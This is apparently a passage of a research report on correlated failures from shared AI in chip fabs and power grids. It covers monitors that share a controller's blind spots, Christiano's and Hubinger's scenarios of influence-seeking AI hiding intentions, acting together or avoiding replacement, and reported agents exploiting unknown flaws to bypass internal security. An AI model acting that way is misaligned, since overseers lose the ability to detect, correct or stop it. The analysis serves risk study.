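*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on industrial control, though not on chipmaking. It had six models write programs for programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as conveyors and grippers, and tested the programs on 100 tasks in a simulated plant. Programs written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs competed for the same equipment.

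All six models struggled with the hard tasks that involved moving machinery. Three never succeeded, and the others succeeded in 16%, 12% and 5% of cases. Even if no two models succeeded in the same case, all six failed in about two thirds of cases. A plant that replaced one model with another would therefore usually have gained nothing on these tasks. But the tasks were hard for every model, and the figures don't show that the failures were alike.

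Faults like these can pass ordinary tests and reach many customers. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) examined programs for the same kind of controller, which reads its sensors and updates its outputs in a repeating cycle. Checking the outputs in every cycle found 157 failures, 34 of which were missed when only every fifth cycle was checked.

The nearest evidence for power grids comes from weather forecasts, which operators use to predict demand and the output of wind and solar plants. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI weather models on 30 dates. By its measure, the models shared about half of their forecast error on the first day and 60% by the fifth. Grid operators who use different AI forecasts could therefore still be wrong on the same day. But all ten models started from the same estimate of current conditions, and weather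 is partly unpredictable for any method. The comparison also left out conventional physics-based forecasts, so it doesn't show that AI has made errors more similar.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-measured case of one software fault reaching many industries at once is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which didn't involve an AI mistake. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some banks and broadcasters lost services. The airlines and hospitals failed together because both had installed the same program, not because one failure caused the other.

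The file contained instructions for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike's program supplied 20 pieces of information, but the file required a 21st, so the program tried to read memory it shouldn't have and crashed. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed with it. CrowdStrike checked such files before release, but a bug in the checking software let this one through.

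CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Some customers had stayed one or two versions behind in case a new version was faulty. This didn't protect them, because the company sent files of this kind to every version at once.

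The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software couldn't catch up. American and United also had to ground flights but recovered sooner. Southwest, the other of the four largest US airlines, was largely unaffected.

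By this report's definitions, the CrowdStrike outage disrupted several sectors but was not a systemic industrial failure. The computers were intact, and CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were running again within a week. The outage mostly affected offices, ticket desks and hospitals, and no large blackout followed. A file that gave every machine tool a slightly wrong setting would have been harder to notice and to undo.

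### Could shared AI disable competitors?

The harm from a joint failure depends largely on whether the sites can do each other's work. An airline and a hospital can't, so their joint failure is roughly as bad as the two separate failures added together. Two airlines can often carry each other's passengers, but not when both are failing, and three of the four largest US airlines were in trouble on the same morning.

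Shared AI might hit competitors in the same way. Chipmakers do similar work and buy many of their machines from the same few companies, such as Applied Materials and KLA. If those companies build AI into their machines and software, rival chipmakers will get the same AI. A fault in it could therefore disable, at the same time, firms that would otherwise fill in for one another, whereas the random pairs of firms in the Ecuadorian model were mostly harmless when they failed together.

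The customer in the earlier example loses 10% of its output if one of its two suppliers stops and all of it if both stop. Each supplier has a 0.001 chance of being down on any given day. If the suppliers' failures are unrelated, joint failures account for only 0.5% of the customer's expected loss. If 5% of the failures have a common cause, joint failures account for about 21%. A complete stoppage becomes 50 times as likely, but the total expected loss rises by only a fifth, so the customer may see little reason to change suppliers.

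This argument is an inference, and it needs data that chipmakers and AI vendors don't normally publish. For a product such as car microcontrollers, researchers would need to know how much each supplier makes, which AI systems can change or stop its production, and which vendor, base model and update channel each system uses. They could then calculate the chance that two randomly chosen units depend on the same AI vendor. If three vendors' systems control 60%, 30% and 10% of output, that chance is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%.

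Comparing this figure with the one for manufacturing as a whole would show whether shared AI is concentrated among competitors. It would be if the figure were 46% among makers of the same chip but 15% among all manufacturers. If the two figures were about the same, a fault in one vendor's AI would be no more likely to affect two competitors than two unrelated firms. Thapa and colleagues call for countries to agree on common reporting standards for AI in infrastructure, partly because many operators rely on the same models and cloud services. Reports that follow such standards could provide some of the data if they named the vendors.

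### Why fabs may be better protected

Fabs tune each process separately. A model that sets etching times has usually learned from one plant's tools, so if its estimate of how a tool responds is wrong, other plants may not have the same error. But local training mainly limits the spread of errors learned at that plant. A mistake in the vendor's code would be present at every site that runs it, and Intel designs its AI agents so that staff can copy them between sites with little retraining.

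Many fabs also keep their production networks separate from the internet, so an overnight update or a cloud outage wouldn't reach the tools directly. This separation can fail, as it did at TSMC in 2018 when a newly installed tool brought in a virus. It also weakens as companies connect AI to more of the plant, and Intel's higher-level agents already run in the company's cloud.

Slow qualification is probably the best protection. Fab engineers try a change on one tool and a few wafers, measure the results, and only then extend it to other tools. This can catch a fault that nobody anticipated, as long as it shows up in the trial. Competing fabs will also tend to finish their trials at different times, so the first to adopt a bad update may discover the problem before the others install it. But a fault that appears only after a rare kind of repair could pass every plant's trial.

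Engineers also make correlated errors, because they attend the same universities, read the same manuals and copy settings that worked elsewhere. In a 2024 incident that did not involve AI, about 60 data centres in Virginia disconnected together because they had similar protection settings. If AI removes some of these errors, it could make joint failures rarer even while introducing new ones.

Shared AI could raise or lower the chance that two sites fail together. For rare failures, that chance is close to β times p, where β is the shared portion of failures and p is each site's chance of failing. If AI cut p from 1,000 to 100 in a million but raised β from 5% to 50%, the chance that both sites fail would stay at about 50 in a million. If β rose only to 20%, that chance would fall to about 20 in a million.

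There is a little evidence on whether people or models share more mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. On 51 of 1,000 pairs, all nine were wrong, which would happen less than once if their errors were independent. Kohli converts the average correlation, 0.391, into a number of effectively independent judges:

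9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

On the same measure, human judges scored between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of questions, so their errors were also correlated, but less than the models' were. The comparison favours people, though, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Judging sentences is also very different from running a fab.

Another advantage of a shared system is that a vendor that learns of a fault at one plant can warn every customer and correct the software once. Ten plants with ten different systems might each have to discover their own faults. But the vendor can help the other plants only if the first one reports the fault, and chipmakers are secretive about production problems.

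These protections make it unlikely that one update will stop many competing fabs at the same time, at least while fabs keep testing changes slowly. They are less effective against a hidden flaw that passes every fab's tests. They also don't cover ordering, shipping and other office systems, which change faster and are more often connected to the cloud. If a failure in those systems stops a fab from shipping chips, it may affect customers as much as a halt in production would.

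### Staged updates

A vendor can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few customers first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases for this type of file and lets customers choose when to receive them.

The delay between stages of an update has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a fault. Suppose a vendor updates 100 plants at a rate of ten a day. If the fault becomes obvious after three days, 30 plants have it. If it takes two weeks, all 100 do. Stages a day apart would have been long enough to catch the fault in CrowdStrike's file, which crashed computers almost at once, but they would do little to contain a small error in etch depth that shows up only when someone tests the finished chips.

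Slower updates also delay repairs. CrowdStrike sent out its files quickly so that customers could recognise new attacks, and a plant that waits a month for an update may run with a known fault for that month. A vendor could send urgent corrections quickly and stage everything else, but the urgent ones would then be more likely to cause a joint failure.

The order in which a vendor updates its customers also matters. If it picks the first ten plants for convenience, they might include both main suppliers of the same chip. It could instead schedule updates so that competing suppliers never receive one in the same week. This would cost little, but the vendor would need to know which of its customers can replace one another, and the companies that buy from them are often better placed to tell it.

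### Mixed vendors

A second vendor protects against a bad update or an outage at the first, as long as the two don't share a cloud host or base model. It protects less against mistakes that different models have in common.

In Ron and colleagues' experiment, taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But more than half of all the failures came from one very bad program, which any two better programs could outvote. That program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times. Voting was therefore very good at removing faults found in only one program, but a group still gave the wrong answer when two of its programs had the same bug.

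*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found similar limits with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from several models raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30%.

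Adding a second vendor can even make simultaneous errors more likely if its product is less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity and found that the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. Suppose two systems from one family are each wrong 10% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong at once 4.2% of the time. If a plant replaces one with an equally accurate system from another family, this falls to 3.3%. But if the replacement is wrong 15% of the time, the figure is 4.3%, slightly higher than before the switch.

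The measured benefit of mixing model families was small too. Two models from the same family both accepted a false statement 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two from different families. With another method of reading the models, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the matched ones. A buyer who wants protection from shared errors should therefore test the actual pair of products, since different company names are weak evidence that the products will make different errors.

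### Independent monitors

An AI monitor adds little if it shares the controller's flaws, as with checks inside a fab. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when the same model builds, protects and tests software, it will tend to miss the same flaws at all three stages. *PLCWorld* gives an example in which one AI workflow wrote both a control program and the rules for checking it. The program was supposed to release an object to a receiving device, but it waited for the device to confirm that it had the object before releasing it, so the object never moved. The program still passed the check because the rules contained the same mistake.

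Adding more monitors wouldn't solve this. In Nagaraj and Lee's mathematical model, monitors that share a foundation model also share blind spots, and neither adding monitors nor having them check at different times removes those blind spots. If ten plants each added a monitor from the same vendor, all ten monitors could therefore miss the same failure.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An engineer could ask two models whether a chamber's pressure is above a certain limit, and separately whether it is at or below that limit. If both models answer yes to both questions, both must be wrong about one of them. But if both consistently report that the pressure is at or below the limit when it is above it, their answers contain no contradiction and the check misses the error.

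Monitors can also fail together because they read the same faulty data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) considers three different models that vote on whether to take an action. If all three read the same corrupted sensor data, one fault is enough to mislead the vote. Three copies of a single model can do better if each reads a separate source, because two sources would have to be faulty to mislead a majority. A flaw in the model could still mislead all three. This suggests that adding a second instrument may protect a fab more than adding a second AI.

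## Does gradual deployment prevent large failures or prepare them?

Gradual deployment can prevent some large failures and make others worse. It lets operators find and fix common faults while the damage is still small, but it helps much less with rare faults that many sites share. And as AI becomes more reliable, companies may stop paying for the people and practice they would need to work without it, which would make the remaining failures last longer. Airlines have learned from small failures for decades, but under conditions that chip plants and power grids only partly meet.

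### Two arguments about small failures

The learning argument holds that small accidents protect industry from big ones. It has four premises:

- AI systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones.
- People notice the small failures and report them.
- The small failures have the same causes as the large ones that would otherwise follow.
- Operators fix those causes before they give AI more control.

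Amazon followed this pattern when it tightened its checks on software changes after the outages of March 2026.

The dependence argument accepts that operators will fix small failures, but treats this as part of the problem:

- Each fix makes AI more reliable, so companies give it more work.
- Fixes remove the common faults first and leave the rare ones, including some that many sites share.
- Companies stop keeping the staff, skills and equipment they would need to work without AI.

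If these premises hold, failures become rarer, but each one affects more of industry and takes longer to recover from.

Both arguments can be right about the same plant. Suppose an AI controller fails ten times a year and staff need four hours to take over each time, so the plant loses 40 hours of production a year. Ten years later the controller fails only once every two years, but the people who knew how to run the plant without it have left, and recovery takes 80 hours. The plant still loses 40 hours a year on average. A customer with two days of stock could cover the four-hour stoppages, but the 80-hour one leaves it 32 hours short.

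### How aviation learned from near misses

Commercial aviation is the best evidence for the learning argument. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airlines automated much of the work of flying over the same period.

Much of the improvement came from learning to share reports of mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but airlines had no system for warning one another. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics about their own errors. The FAA, the aviation regulator, agreed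 not to penalise most unintentional violations if they were reported promptly. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

Even the aviation industry can miss a clear warning. In October 2018, faulty sensor data caused software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The crew cut power to the motor the software was using and landed safely, but the captain left that step out of the written report. The next day, a different crew took off in the same plane, met the same fault and crashed, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis then estimated that the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. Boeing was still working on the fix when a second plane crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157.

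Poor reporting contributed to the Lion Air crash, and a slow repair contributed to the one in Ethiopia. Regulators around the world then grounded all 387 Boeing 737 MAX planes, in most countries for at least 20 months. Air travel continued because airlines had other models to fly. A grid operator that found a dangerous flaw in its only control system would have no other system to switch to.

The conditions for learning are weaker at fabs than at airlines. Everyone notices a plane crash, but a fab's records can show a biased prediction of etch depth as a successful correction. Chipmakers are also secretive about such problems, and they have no well-known system like NASA's for reporting AI faults. An engineer who finds such a fault can warn her own company, as happened at United, while its competitors keep using the same software.

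### Rare faults and fast growth

How gradual deployment must be depends on how rare the dangerous faults are. A fault might appear on average once in 1,000 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant running for one year). If ten plants adopt an AI system and the number doubles every year, they reach 1,000 plant-years in the seventh year, when 640 plants are using it. If only ten more plants adopt it each year, they reach the same total in the fourteenth year, when 140 plants are using it.

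Operators gain the same experience in both cases, but with faster growth, more than four times as many plants have the fault when it first appears. This matters most when many plants are exposed to the trigger at the same time, as with a cold snap or a change of date, because the fault's first appearance could stop hundreds of them at once.

A fault that appears once in ten plant-years would probably show up in the first year or two, whether deployment is fast or gradual. Gradual deployment is therefore best at exposing the faults that operators would meet most often anyway. Slower growth helps with rare faults by limiting how many plants depend on the system before anyone discovers them.

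### Christiano's scenario

Paul Christiano gave the best-known version of the dependence argument in 2019. In his scenario, companies and governments give AI more and more of their work because it performs well. AI systems occasionally fail badly. People know this is dangerous, but they can't measure the overall risk, and reducing it would be expensive. If they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never experience a medium-sized one that would persuade them to spend the money.

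In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. He expects the trigger to be a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail because conditions differ from those they were trained for. Those failures make conditions even more unusual for other systems, which then fail too. He thinks people would find this very hard to withstand unless they had already made a large and costly effort to rely less on fragile machines.

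The scenario also includes AI systems that seek influence, which would be worse than accidents. Christiano argues that training could produce such systems because they would perform well in order to be given more influence. They would stop cooperating once a disaster would leave them better off than continued obedience. An engineer can switch off a faulty etching controller, but people could not remove these capable systems, which Christiano says is the main difference from an ordinary accident.

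Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that being unable to recover from an event doesn't make the event likely. He argued that no country could easily recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, yet nobody expects this, because the leaders would have to coordinate and many have a lot to lose. Wei Dai answered that such failures don't need much coordination, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power separately. A later commenter complained that the scenario never explains why society can recover from some shocks but not others.

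Christiano doesn't present the scenario as the most likely future. He wrote that in his median outcome, people solve the problem of AI systems' intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe. But his argument about dependence would hold even without bad intentions, if AI systems failed together and people could no longer manage without them.

### Would similar AI systems give fewer warnings?

AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah disagreed about whether people would get a warning before a disaster of this kind. Hubinger expected advanced AI systems to resemble one another, because companies would copy them, adapt them from the same base models or train them in similar ways. If one system were secretly working against its operators, the others probably would be too. They could wait for the best moment and act together, so people would see no failed attempt beforehand.

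Shah doubted that similar algorithms would lead to similar intentions, since companies train their systems further for very different tasks. He also listed several ways a warning could still come. An AI system might be too incompetent to hide what it was doing, or try a plan and get caught. It might take a desperate risk because its operators were about to replace it. A researcher might demonstrate the problem, or another AI system might expose it. Shah thought similarity would mainly rule out exposure by another AI. Hubinger replied that AI systems acting together would be less likely to bungle an attempt, and that a system would have less reason to fear replacement if its successor shared its goals.

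Shah and Hubinger disagreed partly about what counts as a warning. Shah included problems that researchers find during training, because these can convince experts. Hubinger saw a difference between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having Chernobyl as an example.

When faults are accidental, similarity between plants can instead help prevent large failures. Accidental failures aren't timed to do the most damage, so the first one can alert operators at every plant that uses the same controller, unless all the plants meet the triggering conditions at once. That exception is hard to dismiss because tests have found correlated errors between models.

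### Accidents that nobody foresees

Charles Perrow argued that small faults in a complex, tightly coupled system can combine in ways nobody foresaw. If so, small failures may not resemble the large ones to come, and fixing each fault separately doesn't remove the combinations. A new safety device can even add some, because it is another part that can interact with the rest.

Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage a complex, tightly coupled system well, because complexity requires people on the spot to be free to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to be drilled to obey a central plan.

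In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to achieve both. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which had far fewer accidents than such dangerous work would suggest. A carrier's crew follows a strict hierarchy in routine work, but even a junior sailor can halt a landing if he sees a hazard. In one case, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. His commanders diverted the planes in the air until the crew found it, and then publicly praised him for speaking up.

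High-reliability organisations learned mainly from near misses, drills and constant training rather than from accidents, because they might not have survived a first serious error. Their equipment also changed slowly. An AI vendor may update its software several times a year, so operators could be learning about a version that has already been replaced. High-reliability research therefore supports gradual deployment only if plants study their near misses and change their systems slowly enough to apply what they learn.

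In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. The military had ample money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. Sagan still found a series of dangerous near misses, which officials often played down to protect their organisations. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better.

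Critics such as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins reply that Perrow's terms are hard to measure and that few accidents fit his theory. Even his leading example, the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, had a precedent. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake of reducing the emergency cooling water. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn other plants, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. The accident was therefore foreseeable, and better reporting might have prevented it.

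### Operators who can no longer take over

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how automation changes the work left to people. Designers automate the easy tasks and leave operators the ones they could not automate, which are usually the hardest. Operators take over only when something unusual has gone wrong, after months with little practice. More reliable automation gives them even less practice, so Bainbridge argued that the best automated systems may need the largest investment in training.

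She also noticed that the effect is delayed. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and still have those skills, but their successors never learned them. A plant could therefore have an excellent first decade with AI, and its managers could mistake the staff's old skills for a lasting safeguard.

Later evidence mostly supports her. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but many had trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Within months, the share of patients in whom these doctors found a growth without AI fell from 28%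 to 22%. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

Air France Flight 447 shows how quickly a handover from autopilot to pilots can go wrong. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little training in flying by hand at high altitude. They raised the nose until the wings lost lift, and the plane hit the sea just over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Air France already knew of similar sensor failures and had started to replace the sensors.

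Yet flying became far safer while automation was eroding pilots' skills. Automation evidently prevented many more accidents than it caused. Airlines also pay to slow the loss of skill, by keeping two trained pilots in the cockpit and testing them regularly in simulators. Bainbridge similarly recommended that factory operators take manual control for a short time on each shift. She warned, though, that operators can use a simulator to rehearse only the faults its designers know about.

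Nobody can run a modern fab entirely by hand, so working without AI would mean going back to simpler control software whose formulas engineers can check. This fallback works only if the plant keeps both the old software and people who know how to set it up.

### AI agents on call

Cloud companies may be the first to test Bainbridge's argument with modern AI. They keep engineers on call at all hours to respond when a service fails. The software entrepreneur Boris Tane argues that AI agents can now do most of this work. He proposes that agents investigate every alert, fix what they can, and page a person only for new problems, with the evidence already gathered. He has founded a company based on this idea but doubts that most teams will adopt it.

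Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that agents will resolve many incidents but worries about the complex ones they can't. Tane expects the agents to recognise their limits and call for help. Hochstein thinks they may instead try one repair after another and make things worse. People would then join late and have to untangle both the original fault and everything the agents did. They might also have to contend with agents that keep changing the system.

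Hochstein argues that automation has to be complex to handle many kinds of trouble, but that complexity makes its behaviour harder to predict. He cites a conference talk about security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents with an ordinary goal had used previously unknown software flaws to get around internal security and finish their tasks, which no reasonable colleague would have done. Hochstein expects models to become harder to predict as they become more capable.

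Hochstein describes a plausible sequence of events but has no data on how often it would occur. The AWS outage of October 2025 offers some support, because engineers had to switch off conventional automation to recover. If agents handled every routine incident for five years, newer engineers might never learn a system well enough to do that.

The OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents also support the learning argument. The agents' behaviour became known, the company discussed it publicly, and an engineer in a different field drew lessons from it before any similar behaviour had stopped a power grid.

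### When preventing small blackouts makes large ones likelier

Researchers can use some power grid models to simulate a mechanism for the dependence argument. Newman, Carreras and colleagues (2004) modelled a grid in which demand slowly rises and engineers strengthen lines that have failed. Small failures lead to improvements, as in the learning argument, but growing demand uses up the new capacity and pushes the grid back towards its limit.

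The team compared two grids. In one, lines could begin to fail, and so to receive upgrades, when they carried 80% of their maximum load. In the other, lines ran without trouble up to the maximum, which gave engineers no early reason to add capacity. The largest blackouts were up to five times as likely in the second grid.

Other improvements had no such drawback. Doubling every line cut the number of large blackouts by almost 30%, though tripling them added little. In earlier work with the same model, the researchers reduced the chance that an overloaded line would fail, and large blackouts became rarer while small ones became more common. The harm therefore comes when engineers make parts more reliable and then use the gain to run the whole system closer to its limit, not whenever they prevent small failures. The researchers note that companies are under strong economic pressure to use any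 spare capacity.

One result supports the learning argument. Newman and colleagues also tried strengthening heavily loaded lines at the end of each day, before they failed, and this worked about as well as waiting until after a blackout to strengthen lines. If real systems behave similarly, operators can learn from signs of strain instead of waiting for accidents.

*Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* (2011) adds that engineers may reduce blackouts of every size without changing the ratio of large to small ones. But in a later model, described in *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016), several kinds of preventive maintenance made large blackouts rarer by keeping the grid away from the edge of collapse.

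All of these models are based on self-organized criticality, the theory that grids drift towards that edge by themselves. Some researchers reject this theory. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* finds that the gaps between North American blackouts don't follow the pattern it predicts. Nesti and colleagues explain large blackouts by the size of cities instead. If these critics are right, the drift that makes small fixes backfire may be weak or absent in real grids.

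Models of power grids also disagree about blackout sizes. Some produce blackouts of every size, while others produce only very small or very large ones. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) found that the outcome depends on details such as how much overload a line can tolerate and the order in which overloaded lines fail. In a grid with failures of every size, operators would probably see some medium-sized blackouts before a huge one, but a grid that produces only the two extremes could go directly from a long series of tiny failures to a collapse. Christiano's fear that medium-sized warnings would be missing is realistic for the second kind of grid.

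History only weakly supports either argument. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010) cites a finding by Hines and colleagues that large US blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to prevent them. The grid's record is much worse than aviation's, and it suggests that what engineers learned barely offset new strains on the grid. But it doesn't show that their fixes made large blackouts more likely, and changes in how utilities report blackouts could hide a real trend.

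An AI system that predicts power line failures could make large failures less likely or more likely, depending on how the grid operator uses it. If the operator carries the same load and uses the predictions to avoid unexpected failures, the grid becomes safer. If the operator uses them to carry more power through the same lines, the grid may have fewer small failures but a higher risk of a very large one.

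### What experts and forecasters expect

Surveys provide little evidence about which argument is right. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts could read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual.

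The survey counted an event as a catastrophe if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. By one estimate, the 2021 chip shortage cost the car industry about twice that amount in revenue, although lost revenue isn't quite the same as a direct loss. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophe by this definition without expecting industry to collapse.

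The experts rated manufacturing among the less vulnerable sectors, in a group with agriculture, mining and construction. Saeri and colleagues attribute this to the limited use of AI in such sectors, so the rating could change as factories adopt more of it. The rating is also an average across the group, so it isn't specific to chip plants.

Overreliance ranked eighth when experts named the risks that most concerned them, but only twentieth by expected severity. These rankings are a poor guide to industrial dependence because the survey's definition of overreliance included emotional attachment to chatbots. In more relevant comments, one expert expected many narrow AI systems, such as those that manage power grids, to cause numerous smaller harms. Another feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to turn them off to find out what had gone wrong.

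The participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. Nobody asked them whether gradual deployment makes large accidents more or less likely.

*Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), a press release from the consultancy Gartner, predicts that this will happen by 2028. Its example is a model that misclassifies a change in electricity demand as instability and cuts power to whole regions. The press release gives no probability or method, and refers readers to a report for Gartner's clients. CybersecAsia criticised the lack of a transparent method and argued that poor management of automated accounts and permissions is a more immediate problem than AI itself.

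It would also be hard to judge whether the forecast had come true. In 2021 the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel pipeline, shut it down as a precaution after an attack on its business computers. If an operator did the same after an AI error, people might disagree about whether AI caused the shutdown or it was a sensible human decision. Amazon and its critics have already had a similar argument over much smaller outages.

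Gartner recommends that every such system have an override that lets authorised people take control. This is good advice, but an override only stops the AI, and someone still has to run the plant afterwards.

### Measuring which argument is winning

A falling number of accidents fits both arguments, so operators need other measures to tell them apart.

| Measure | Sign of learning | Sign of dependence |
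|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Fewer occur, and staff still report minor ones | Reports dry up, or the same fault recurs at other sites |
| Time to restore production without AI | Steady or falling | Rising each year |
| Staff who have run the plant without AI in the past year | Enough for every shift | A few long-serving engineers |

A fall in reported near misses may mean that fewer happened or that people stopped reporting them. A plant could check which by deliberately introducing harmless faults, such as a false reading in a test system. If staff report eight of ten deliberate faults and 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real faults. If they later report only four of ten deliberate faults and 20 real ones, there were probably still about 50, although reports of real faults have halved. This assumes that real faults are as easy to notice as deliberate ones.

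A plant can measure recovery time by deliberately switching off the AI. If it does so for one eight-hour shift every three months, and output falls by 10% during those shifts, the drills take up 32 hours a year and reduce annual output by about 0.04%. A drill can go wrong, so a fab might begin with one group of tools and a few test wafers. A grid operator could run most drills in a simulator, though these would have the weakness that Bainbridge identified.

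The earliest sign of dependence on AI may be a fall in the number of staff who can run a plant without it. Suppose a plant has 60 such people and needs 30 to cover every shift. If 10% of them leave each year and nobody trains replacements, the plant drops below 30 in the seventh year. Its accident record could still be improving then, which managers might take as a reason to cut training further.

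## Could industry lose the ability to repair itself?

A plant that can no longer run without its AI will recover slowly from a failure, but it can still buy parts and hire specialists from elsewhere. The damage would become permanent only if the companies that supply those parts and specialists had also stopped, and each needed another's help to restart. No modern economy has suffered this, and only an extremely broad failure could cause it. A recovery lasting years is more plausible, because some grid and fab machines already take one to four years to replace.

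### How repairs can wait for one another

Chip plants need electricity, specialised machines, very pure chemicals and gases, and skilled staff. Grids need electronic controls, which contain chips, and transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between power stations and customers. AI operators need chips and data centres, and the data centres need power. If chip plants and grids come to depend on AI, all three industries will depend on one another. Any one of them can normally recover with help from the others, but if they all stopped at once, each might have to wait for another to restart.

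Danziger and Barabási (2020), in *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks*, studied this kind of dependence, in which damage to one network slows repairs to another. In their model, a share d of a network's working sites fails each day, and crews repair a share r of the failed ones. The share out of service settles at

f = 1/(1 + r/d)

If 1% of working sites fail each day and crews repair 20% of the failed ones, about 5% are out of service at any time. Now suppose the crews rely on a second network, such as roads or phones, and a share s of it has failed near the fault. The repair rate drops to

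r(1 − αs)

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how much repairs depend on the second network. With α = 1 and half of the second network down, crews repair only 10% of failed sites a day, and about 9% are out of service.

When two networks depend on each other in this way, they still recover from small amounts of damage. But after a large enough disaster, neither works well enough to support repairs to the other. Both networks then stay down, even though crews could easily restore either one if the other were working. Danziger and Barabási call this a "catch 22".

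A little independence between networks can prevent this. Suppose two interdependent networks have both collapsed, with the failure and repair rates above. If sites have four links on average, each network regains a connected core only when f falls below 75%. If crews can do 1% of their normal work without the other network, f settles at 83% and both networks stay collapsed. If they can do 2%, f falls to 71%, each network regains a connected core, and repairs speed up. The rates are invented, but the example suggests why satellite phones and stored diesel can matter so much, since they let crews do some work without the other network.

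Danziger and Barabási also collected data on more than 5 million American power outages in 2019. At most utilities, repairs kept pace with damage 95% of the time, but they fell behind in the largest events. When a tropical storm flooded the Houston area that September, crews repaired more than 95% of outages within ten hours if they were over 30 kilometres from a flooded road, but only 60% if they were within five kilometres. A general shortage of crews can't explain this, because repairs far from the floods went as fast as usual.

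Real loops have also occurred on a small scale. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, pumps needed electricity to drain some flooded roads, and crews needed those roads to restore the electricity. These loops delayed recovery but didn't prevent it. The model predicts permanent loops, but nobody has observed one in a real power grid.

### The hardest machines to replace

Large transformers are the grid's weakest point in a long emergency. A survey of the US market by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025 found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid (Power Magazine). Some high-capacity units take up to four years (ESS News, *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*, 2026). Before the pandemic, waits were typically 7–14 months (Fayyaz, *24+ Month Lead Times*, 2026).

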